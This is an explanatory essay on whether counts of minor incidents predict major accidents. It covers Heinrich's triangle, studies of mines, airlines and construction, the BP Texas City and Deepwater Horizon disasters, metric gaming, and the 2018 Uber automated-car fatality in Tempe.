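Heinrich claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with no injury. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) traces the ratio to his analysis of about 50,000 incidents. The ratio is usually drawn as a triangle, with the 300 no-injury accidents at the base and the one major-injury accident at the top.

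He also compared an injury to the last of five falling dominoes. The first stood for a worker's ancestry and social environment, the second for a personal fault such as recklessness, the third for an unsafe act or a physical hazard, and the fourth for the accident itself. Removing the third domino would keep the last two upright. Because Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts, the obvious way to remove it was to watch workers and correct them.

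Heinrich's 88% is far higher than the 8% that Reason attributed to operators in nuclear plants, but it depends just as much on how far back the investigator looked. If a worker puts a hand into an unguarded press, one investigator may blame the worker's carelessness and another the missing guard. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check how he classified such cases.

In 1969 Frank Bird, an American safety specialist, published a different ratio based on about 1.75 million accident reports. For each serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible harm. Bird had already used the triangle to argue that minor and major accidents have similar causes and that luck decides how badly someone is hurt, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024), a study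 of construction injuries. Heinrich, by contrast, applied his ratio only to accidents of the same kind in later editions of his book.

People who cite the triangle may mean that small accidents are more common than large ones, that the two have the same causes, or that preventing small ones will prevent large ones. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but it does not help a manager much, because it does not show that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones. Scratches are more common than plane crashes, for example, but an airline would not expect to prevent crashes by preventing scratches.

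### Deaths in American mines

Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested whether a mine with more minor accidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Their data covered 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, nearly three-quarters of them stone, sand or gravel operations. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

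The raw counts do not form a triangle. For every permanently disabling injury, there were about 62 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days, 30 other reportable injuries, and only 14 reportable events without an injury. The base is narrow because the law requires mines to report an event without an injury only if it is a dangerous type, such as an unplanned roof fall or a gas explosion, so a dropped hammer that hits no one is not counted.

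Yorio and Moore expressed their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event in one year multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.10. They first looked at each type of event separately, then adjusted for the other types and for the hours that people worked at the mine:

| Each additional event in the previous year | Odds ratio by itself | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
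| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without an injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect came from the size of the mine. A mine with ten times the working hours had about six times the odds of a year with at least one death, by the paper's figures. Large mines have more sprained ankles and more deaths because they have more people. After adjusting for mine size, the number of ordinary injuries barely improved the prediction of deaths.

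Events without an injury remained a significant predictor of deaths. In the year before a death, mines recorded nearly seven times as many of these events per hour worked as other mines did, but only about twice as many lost-time injuries. About three-quarters of the events were failures to control a deadly hazard, the fall of rock from the roof or the working face.

Another possible explanation for some of the association is that some kinds of mine are more dangerous than others, which the analysis did not adjust for. Underground coal mines, unlike gravel pits, have roofs that can fall, and underground mining may be more deadly for other reasons too.

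Yorio and Moore found a pattern closer to a triangle when they grouped mines by the number of lost and restricted days. After adjustment for hours, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines with none. Mines with 1 to 16 days had about the same odds as those with none. They chose these groups after trying several others, so the exact boundaries deserve little weight.

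They rejected the idea of a fixed ratio, and their own figures show why. They calculated that about 83 near misses had the same effect as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the correct number is about 25 from their unadjusted results and about 16 from the adjusted ones.

They also concluded that mines can reduce their risk of a death by reducing minor incidents. This goes further than the evidence, because the study observed mines without testing any safety programme. A mine may have fewer roof falls because its rock is stronger.

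The study provides even less evidence about disasters, because it counted a year with one death the same as a year with a mass-casualty explosion, and few of the 668 fatal years would have included an explosion on that scale. Many of the deaths were probably individual accidents in Reason's sense, with few safeguards between the miner and the hazard.

### Airlines with more incidents were not more deadly

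A fatal airline crash is usually closer to an organisational accident, since an aircraft has many layers of protection. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the major American airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die:

*Q* = *V* / *N*

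*N* is the number of flights, and *V* is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each flight. If an airline makes 10 million flights and has two fatal crashes, one killing everyone aboard and the other a fifth of the passengers, *V* is 1.2 and the risk is about 1 in 8.3 million.

They then compared this risk with each airline's rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. If the triangle worked as a forecast, the correlation should have been positive, but it was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents. Airlines with more of these events tended to have slightly fewer deaths. Barnett (1997) had pointed out in *Up Where We Belong?* that the measure became worse when he removed the minor events, although one might expect serious events to be the better guide.

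Changes in the rate of incidents and accidents over time were also a poor guide to the risk of death. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the reported rate at major American domestic airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Some of the increase may have come from better reporting, in which case a rising count could be a good sign.

Fatal crashes were so rare that luck could explain the differences between airlines, so these results do not show that incidents protect passengers. Among the large, long-established carriers, USAir had about five times the death risk of the others in 1987–1996, but about a fifth of their risk in the previous decade. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines were equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have had such a large share of the losses. If the airlines were about equally safe, no indicator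 could have ranked them correctly.

The comparison is still a problem for anyone who wants to judge an airline by its number of incidents, because the record contains no evidence that this method works. But Barnett and Wang thought that safety specialists should learn whatever they could from each nonfatal event, which requires reading the reports as well as counting them.

### Do small and large accidents have the same causes?

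Earlier research gave mixed answers. In their review, Yorio and Moore cite a 1998 Finnish study by Saloniemi and Oksanen as support for the view that minor and major accidents have different causes. They cite a 2004 study by Wright and van der Schaaf, which included a test on British railways, as support for the view that the causes are similar.

The North American construction study tried to settle the question by comparing 38 incidents: 13 serious or fatal injuries, 13 minor injuries, and 12 incidents that could have been serious but were not. A panel of safety specialists read descriptions from which the researchers had removed the outcome, and voted on whether each of seven factors was present. (The paper is inconsistent about whether people who had supplied a case took part in discussing it.)

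The clearest difference was in direct controls, the study's term for safeguards that still work when someone makes a mistake, such as a machine guard. The panel found that a direct control was missing or inadequate in all 13 serious cases but in only one of the 13 minor ones. The work plan was missing, inadequate or ignored in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. Growing used to a risk was common in both groups, at 77% of the serious cases and 85% of the minor ones.

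The study concluded that human factors did not distinguish serious injuries from minor ones. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of only 13 cases in each group. The panel found poor hazard recognition in 92% of serious cases and 54% of minor ones, a large difference that a bigger sample might well have confirmed.

The definitions of the groups also shaped the result. A minor case had to involve less than 500 joules of energy. A potentially serious one had to involve more than 1,500 joules, about the energy of an 80 kg worker falling 1.9 metres, and lack a direct control. The potentially serious incidents therefore matched the serious injuries on missing controls partly because they were defined that way. The study mainly shows that small injuries from small hazards differ from severe injuries from large ones.

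The safety researcher Linda Bellamy got a different answer in 2015 by comparing Dutch accidents that involved the same hazard. *The Things That Hurt People* reports that every cause she identified in the fatal accidents also appeared in the nonfatal ones, though not equally often. In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the nonfatal ones. The nonfatal accidents she studied were serious, so the finding does not extend to minor injuries such as cut fingers.

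Bellamy's result and the construction study are compatible. A worker who survives a fall from a roof and one who dies may both have lacked a guard rail, and the difference may be what they landed on. Bird's idea that luck decides the severity is therefore reasonable for two falls from the same roof, but it doesn't extend to a trip on a kerb, which has little in common with either fall.

In *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, Martin and Black (2015) estimated that 21% of the incidents reported at seven multinational companies could have been much worse. Among injuries that were not serious, the proportion ranged from 10% to 36% depending on the company. They compared two broken feet, one from stepping on a rock in a car park and one from a forklift truck. Both appear in the American injury log as the same kind of case.

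Their figures call for some caution because the companies supplied the case reports themselves and were already worried that serious injuries were not falling along with minor ones. Judging what could have happened also requires guesswork, although different assessors agreed more than 90% of the time. The study deliberately left out fires, explosions and other process accidents with several deaths, so its 21% does not show how many incidents were warnings of a disaster.

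### If minor injuries fall, do deaths fall too?

If the ratio in the triangle were fixed, deaths and minor injuries would always fall by the same percentage. Thomas Krause reported in *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention* that nonfatal injury rates in the United States fell by 51% between 1993 and 2007, while fatal injury rates fell by only 24%. Krause ran a safety consultancy and was promoting a new approach to preventing deaths, so he had an interest in showing that the old one had failed, but the figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

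Deaths may have fallen more slowly because companies worked on the wrong hazards. Underreporting could also explain the difference, since it is much easier to leave a sprain out of the log, or record it as something milder, than to do the same with a death. Krause himself warned about "creative classification" of injuries. If reporting became less complete, the true fall was smaller than 51%.

Finnish construction showed the opposite trend. *Rakennusalan tyoturvallisuuden kehitys* (2023), a report on safety in the industry, found particularly good progress on severe accidents over about ten years, while the number of small accidents stayed roughly the same. Under-reporting of small accidents cannot easily explain that pattern. Together, the American and Finnish trends are strong evidence against a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. Even so, some measures that prevent minor injuries,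 such as guard rails, can also prevent deaths.

Krause also gave a more careful argument for paying attention to minor injuries. A workplace with many of them probably has poor leadership or a poor safety culture, which can also cause serious accidents. This agrees with Reason's view that culture can weaken every safeguard at once. A high injury rate may therefore be a reason to worry about everything else on the site, but the argument doesn't show that a low rate means the site is safe, as managers often assume. A low rate may mean only that the company has worked hard to prevent falls, as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed.

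### Falls and leaks

An invented chemical plant shows how badly a total can mislead. The plant has 1,000 incidents a year. Of these, 950 are falls, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a disaster, perhaps because someone falls against a valve. The other 50 are leaks of flammable gas, each with a 1 in 500 chance. The expected number of disasters a year is

950 × 1/100,000 + 50 × 1/500 = 0.0095 + 0.1 = 0.1095

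or about one every nine years. Leaks make up 5% of the incidents and 91% of the risk.

| Change at the plant | Incidents a year | Expected disasters a year | Effect on disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1095 | – |
| Half as many falls | 525 | 0.1048 | Down 4% |
| Half as many leaks | 975 | 0.0595 | Down 46% |
| Half as many falls, 10% more leaks | 530 | 0.1148 | Up 5% |

Halving the falls cuts the incident total by 47.5% but barely changes the risk of a disaster, while halving the leaks removes nearly half the risk but cuts the total by only 2.5%. In the last row, the total drops by 47% even though the plant becomes more dangerous. A company that bases bonuses on the total will therefore reward a manager who halves the falls more than one who halves the leaks. Any count that mixes events with very different potential for harm has this problem, including a count of AI incidents.

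The plant should still try to prevent falls, because they hurt people, but it should not treat the number of falls as evidence about the risk of an explosion.

Counting leaks separately would be much better, but still not enough. Suppose that a leak causes a disaster only if the gas detector fails (1 time in 10), the automatic shutdown fails (1 in 10) and the gas ignites (1 in 5). If these events are independent, each leak has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster. Now suppose that poor maintenance makes the detectors fail half the time. The chance rises to 1 in 100 per leak, and the plant's total risk becomes almost five times as high, but it still has 50 leaks and 950 falls a year.

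Noticing this requires asking what happened after each leak began. If the detector stayed silent and a passing worker smelled the gas, the incident report shows that the detector missed the leak, which a count of leaks would not show. Safety specialists call such an event a precursor, meaning that it could have led to a major accident if other safeguards had also failed. A few precursors can be very informative. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a single incident, would hardly have changed any annual total, yet it gave clear warning of the accident at Three Mile Island.

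Near misses are therefore useful evidence about a major accident when they involve the hazard that could cause it and the safeguards meant to control it. The roof falls in the mines and the ferry sailings with open bow doors before Zeebrugge were evidence of this kind, unlike, say, a sprained ankle on one of those ferries.

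## Texas City, 2005: low injury rates before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) called the disaster an organisational accident, in Reason's terms. It found that a very low injury rate had misled BP about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and major releases of dangerous substances. Injury figures had been improving before the explosion, and BP's senior executives thought that safety was too.

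### How the tower overflowed

The explosion began with a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separated a petrol-like liquid called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. Operators began refilling it at 2:15 a.m. after a month of maintenance. The written procedure was to fill the tower until the level gauge read 50%, but they filled it until the gauge read 99%. Crews often did this because the level fluctuated during startup, and running out of liquid at the bottom could damage the furnace. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the base, and the liquid was already about four feet above the top of that span.

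The day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the control board operator closed the valve that let heavy raffinate out. For about three hours, liquid flowed in and little or none came out.

| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
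| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The gauge measured the upward push of the liquid on a hanging weight, which increases as the liquid rises around it. Once the liquid covers the weight, the push depends only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the raffinate and making it less dense, so the reading fell as the tower filled. The gauge also had the wrong density setting, which kept the reading below 100%.

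Nothing else in the control room corrected this impression. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but crews were used to that during a startup. An independent alarm failed to sound because its parts were worn. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years. Poor maintenance had disabled both the independent alarm and the sight glass, making this a common-cause failure.

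A simple calculation could have shown that the tower was overfilling. Raffinate was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. In three hours, this would add 105,000 gallons to a tower that held about 155,000, raising the level by about 115 feet even before the liquid expanded. A faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even with that subtracted, the calculated rise would have been about 90 feet. The operator had not been trained to do this calculation, and the control system showed the flows in and out on separate screens.

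At about 1:14 p.m. the liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran 148 feet (45 metres) down the outside of the tower to three relief valves. A column of liquid adds a pressure of

*p* = *ρgh*

where *ρ* is its density, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is its height. If the raffinate was about two-thirds as dense as water, the full pipe added 670 × 9.81 × 45 ≈ 296,000 pascals, or 43 pounds per square inch (psi). This matches the recorded rise from about 21 to 64 psi. The relief valves opened at 40 to 42 psi and stayed open for six minutes.

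The relief valves released about 51,900 gallons of liquid towards a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall vent stack open to the air. The drum and stack together could hold only 22,800 gallons. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top of the stack. This liquid evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited.

All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet (37 metres) from the drum. They were there for maintenance work on other equipment, and none of them needed to be nearby for the startup.

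### The crew's acts and the decisions behind them

BP's own investigation emphasised the crew's actions, and EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports its finding that failure to follow procedures was a critical factor. BP was probably right on this narrow point. The procedure required the operator to set the outlet valve to automatic, at a 50% level. The faulty gauge never read below 78% while the tower was filling, so an automatic valve would have opened and let liquid out.

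There were other active failures. The crew heated the tower faster than the procedure allowed. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

The crew behaved much as other crews had. The CSB examined computer records of 19 startups over five years, including the fatal one, and found that the liquid level had risen beyond the gauge's range in 15. Only one startup had kept both level and pressure within their limits. Managers could have looked at the same records. Instead, they certified the startup procedure as up to date every year, although it gave no advice on the swings in level that crews were trying to control.

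BP had also made the board operator's difficult job harder. In 1999 it merged two control board positions into one, and later added a third unit to the same operator's duties. BP estimated that the routine work took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting startups. A 2001 review recommended a second board operator during startups, but managers did not provide one for this part of the unit. The board operator on 23 March had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and the board operators had no simulator to practise on.

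The problem with the vent dated from the 1950s, when the refinery installed the drum and stack without a flare, which burns escaping gas before it can form a cloud. Amoco, the previous owner, had a policy of replacing this type of vent whenever it made major modifications, but in 1997 it installed similar equipment instead. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough for this unit too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The $150,000 was only the difference in cost between the two pipe sizes, not the full cost of a safe system, but the decision gave up a convenient chance to build one.

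In September 2004 a team reviewing the placement of the first trailer noted correctly that it would be less than 350 feet from process equipment, so BP's rules required an analysis of the explosion risk. Nobody on the team was trained to do the analysis, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP later put nine more trailers in the same area without a review.

Cost influenced many of these decisions, as it did at NASA. BP set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, which led fairly directly to the training cuts. Those targets don't explain the vent, since Amoco had turned down several plans to replace such systems before BP took over, mostly because of their cost. A larger budget also wouldn't have made anybody look at the startup records, which were already on the refinery's computers.

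### What the injury rate left out

BP's main measure of safety was the recordable injury rate:

*R* = 200,000 × *N* / *H*

*N* is the number of injuries serious enough to record and *H* is the total hours worked, so *R* is roughly the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death the same as any other recordable injury. At a site with 2,600 full-time workers, three deaths in a year would raise the rate by 0.12, and three fewer recordable wrist sprains would cancel that increase.

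Three major incidents killed three people at Texas City in 2004. Several layers of staff handled the refinery's results, each combining them with figures from elsewhere. The summary that reached BP's chief executive included praise for "real advancements" in safety performance that year but no mention of the deaths or the incidents.

BP used performance contracts to motivate its managers, and safety rewards at Texas City were based mainly on injury figures and workers' behaviour. A manager who replaced a vent would have spent a lot of money and left the injury rate unchanged. BP required its refineries to report injuries, spills and chemical releases, but it had no explicit measure of process safety.

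Other information was much less reassuring:

- Between 1994 and 2004 the same vent system had eight serious incidents. Six produced a vapour cloud at or near ground level, and two involved fires. The owners investigated only three.
- A 2003 audit judged that "the condition of infrastructure and assets is poor".
- A 2004 audit found that many relief valves lacked basic engineering calculations, a problem the refinery had known about for some ten years. A fifth of open process safety actions were overdue.
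- In January 2005 a survey by the consultancy Telos reported that workers saw understaffing as a major cause of accidents.
- The key risks that the site identified for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone".

After three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three of the company's process safety engineers recognized that figures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. They published this conclusion in 2004, the year before the explosion, and one of them was the process safety manager at Texas City.

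It is harder to say whether anyone should have expected this particular explosion. The 2001 and 2004 process safety audits did not single out the unit, and a 2003 list of the site's 80 greatest major accident risks included neither the unit nor the blowdown drums. An earlier safety review had dismissed the possibility of overfilling the tower because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm, but nobody then put those instruments on the list of critical equipment that needed special maintenance. People did look for latent conditions, as Reason advised, but they missed an important one. The eight incidents at the vent were the best warning, because they involved the same hazard and the same weak safeguard.

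The regulator also focused on injury rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high, which left less attention for sites with few injuries but a risk of explosion.

### The Baker Panel

During its investigation, the CSB urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine all five of its American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the panel, and its members included Douglas Wiegmann, who helped develop the HFACS accident classification. The panel did not try to determine the causes of the explosion, so its report is evidence about BP's refineries in general.

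It found significant process safety problems at all five. BP had made real progress on personal safety, but it had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted in Izundu).

Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) also warned in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, much as Reason had, that a long period without an accident can lead to complacency while controls decay. A company therefore needs a measure that changes as controls decay, before an accident happens.

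### Counting leaks, near misses and overdue work

The American Petroleum Institute published a standard for such measures, known as RP 754, in April 2010. It has four tiers, and the events at Texas City show what each would cover:

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a large threshold amount | The explosion |
| 2 | Smaller releases with lesser consequences | Some of the earlier releases from the vent, depending on their size |
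| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Startups in which the pressure exceeded the relief valves' settings |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management systems | Overdue safety actions |

Companies can use Tiers 1 and 2 to compare themselves with each other, while Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a plant's own managers. The tiers look like Heinrich's triangle, but they leave out slips and falls unconnected with a release.

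The lower tiers are necessary because serious releases are too rare for yearly counts to show reliably whether the risk has changed. If a refinery averages one Tier 1 event a year, and the events are independent, it has a 37% chance of having none in a given year. If the expected rate doubles, that chance is still 14%, so managers could easily miss the change. They would notice if minor releases doubled from 50 a year to 100.

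Safety specialists often call the measures at the lower end "leading" indicators, because they may change before an accident, and call counts of accidents "lagging". The CSB lists examples from the British safety regulator, such as the percentage of instruments that staff tested on time. Andrew Hopkins, who studied the Texas City disaster in detail, argued in 2009 that the distinction was confused and not very important. A failed alarm test comes after the poor maintenance that caused it but before any explosion, so it is both lagging and leading. He thought a useful indicator should measure how well the controls on a hazard are working and count events frequent enough to give a meaningful rate.

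By this standard, the number of overdue inspections is only a moderately good indicator. It shows whether people did the work, not the condition of the equipment. The proportion of alarms that fail when tested would be better, as long as the test is realistic. Technicians at Texas City often tested the blowdown drum's alarm by pushing its float up with a rod. The float was damaged and did not set off the alarm during the accident, but it could pass this test because the rod lifted it.

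Tier 3 has its own weakness, because a plant can count departures from a limit only if it has set one. BP had software for recording when equipment went outside its safe range, but it had not set an upper limit for the liquid level in this tower or switched on the feature that reported such events to managers.

### When pay depends on the number

Any of these indicators becomes less reliable once it affects someone's pay. Economists call this Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People can improve the number by reducing the danger, but it is usually easier to improve the number without doing so.

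The simplest way to inflate a measure of completed safety work is to record work that nobody did. An audit of training at Texas City found that only 25% of the unit's operators received annual appraisals, while the performance record of the person responsible for them showed 100%. Records also described a programme of emergency discussions for crews, but auditors found no evidence of it. Maintenance staff could close a job on the computer without finishing it. It isn't clear that anyone did these things for a bonus, but a company that based bonuses on appraisals, drills or repairs recorded as complete would have paid for work that had not been done.

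Accurate records can mislead too. For example, a maintenance team that does all 180 of its quick checks but none of its 20 long inspections of critical alarms can truthfully report that it has completed 90% of its inspections. Managers can also postpone due dates or classify a release as too small to count.

Rewarding low numbers of leaks or near misses may be worse, because the company depends on its staff to report them. The CSB found that some workers at Texas City already feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and a bonus for few reports would give them another reason to keep quiet. Independent checks on a sample of records make cheating harder, and a company can reward useful reports instead of low totals, but neither measure removes the problem completely.

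### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010 gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused lost working time. A few hours before the explosion, the team had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed.

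The measures developed for refineries were hard to apply to drilling. Hopkins argued that the important precursor on a rig is a "kick", an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well, because an uncontrolled kick can become a blowout. On 8 March the crew had taken about half an hour to notice a kick at the same well. How quickly crews detect kicks would have been a much better indicator than the number of days without an injury.

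Transocean later told its shareholders that, by the statistical measures it used, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. It paid its executives part of their safety bonus. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

BP had not permanently solved the problem at its refineries. In 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five sites the Baker Panel had examined. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, links the two accidents.

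## Tempe, 2018: an automated car kills a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. People had run the startup at Texas City by hand, but software was driving this car. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch it and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives her inattention as the probable cause, but much of the report concerns decisions by Uber and the regulators.

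### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. Its software used lasers, radar and cameras to detect objects, and sorted them into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view.

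| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down |
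| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; delay ends and an alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | – | Turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual behaviour of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle to follow its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but after each change the software had only one position for her and could not calculate her direction.

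Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path, she was about 22 metres ahead. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), the maximum Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

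Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. This was a reasonable concern. Its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, although the NTSB did not link these to sudden braking.

Removing the delay would have made only a modest difference by itself. The software could increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² every second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking and had only 1.2. If the car had started to brake at once from 19.3 m/s (43 mph), its speed at impact would have been roughly

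*v* = 19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² ≈ 15.7 m/s

or 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the car would have reached full permitted braking in 0.35 seconds, and a similar estimate gives about 27 mph. The software's greater weakness was that it had detected Herzberg more than four seconds earlier without recognising the danger.

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

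### The missing safeguards

Watching the phone was an active failure, and also a violation in Reason's sense, because Uber's rules forbade it. The local trigger was Herzberg's decision to cross at night in front of an oncoming car, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. But Uber had good reason to expect people to cross in places like that. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this, but it had not prepared its software for jaywalkers.

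The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With Volvo's system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before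 hitting it.

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier and had the driver do both jobs, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations looked after safety as an extra duty and had no experience managing it.

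Regulators did little to make up for this. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required a written safety statement only if nobody would be in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for vehicles, had none for automated driving and only invited companies to submit assessments of their own safety.

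Only one person died, but by the safeguards test the crash was closer to an organisational accident than an individual one. Unusually, Uber itself had removed two of the safeguards.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automatic system inadequately, typically because it seldom fails. People generally get worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. Researchers have found complacency among air traffic controllers and in simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had blamed overreliance on automation for earlier car crashes.

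Operator complacency can cancel out improvements to the system. Suppose that driving software mishandles one dangerous situation in 100, and that an alert operator misses one in ten of those. Together they fail once in 1,000 dangerous situations. Engineers then improve the software so that it mishandles only one in 500, but the operator gets so used to its success that they miss half of those. The combined failure rate is still one in 1,000.

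Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. On the crash trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explains only part of her behaviour. The streaming began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull journey. Complacency better explains why she thought she could safely watch a show.

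Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Reason had warned about this tokenism, since the company dealt with individual offenders without asking how many others it had missed. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

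Those 18 cases were much better precursors than the collisions in Uber's records. A collision in which another driver hits the car from behind reveals little about whether the software and operator will notice a pedestrian, but when the operator is on the phone, the last safeguard is missing. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". This is close to Reason's claim that people can find latent conditions without foreseeing the trigger. Landsberg was writing in hindsight, but Uber already knew about the operators' phone use and about jaywalkers.

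### One conviction

The NTSB listed three failures by Uber as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes.

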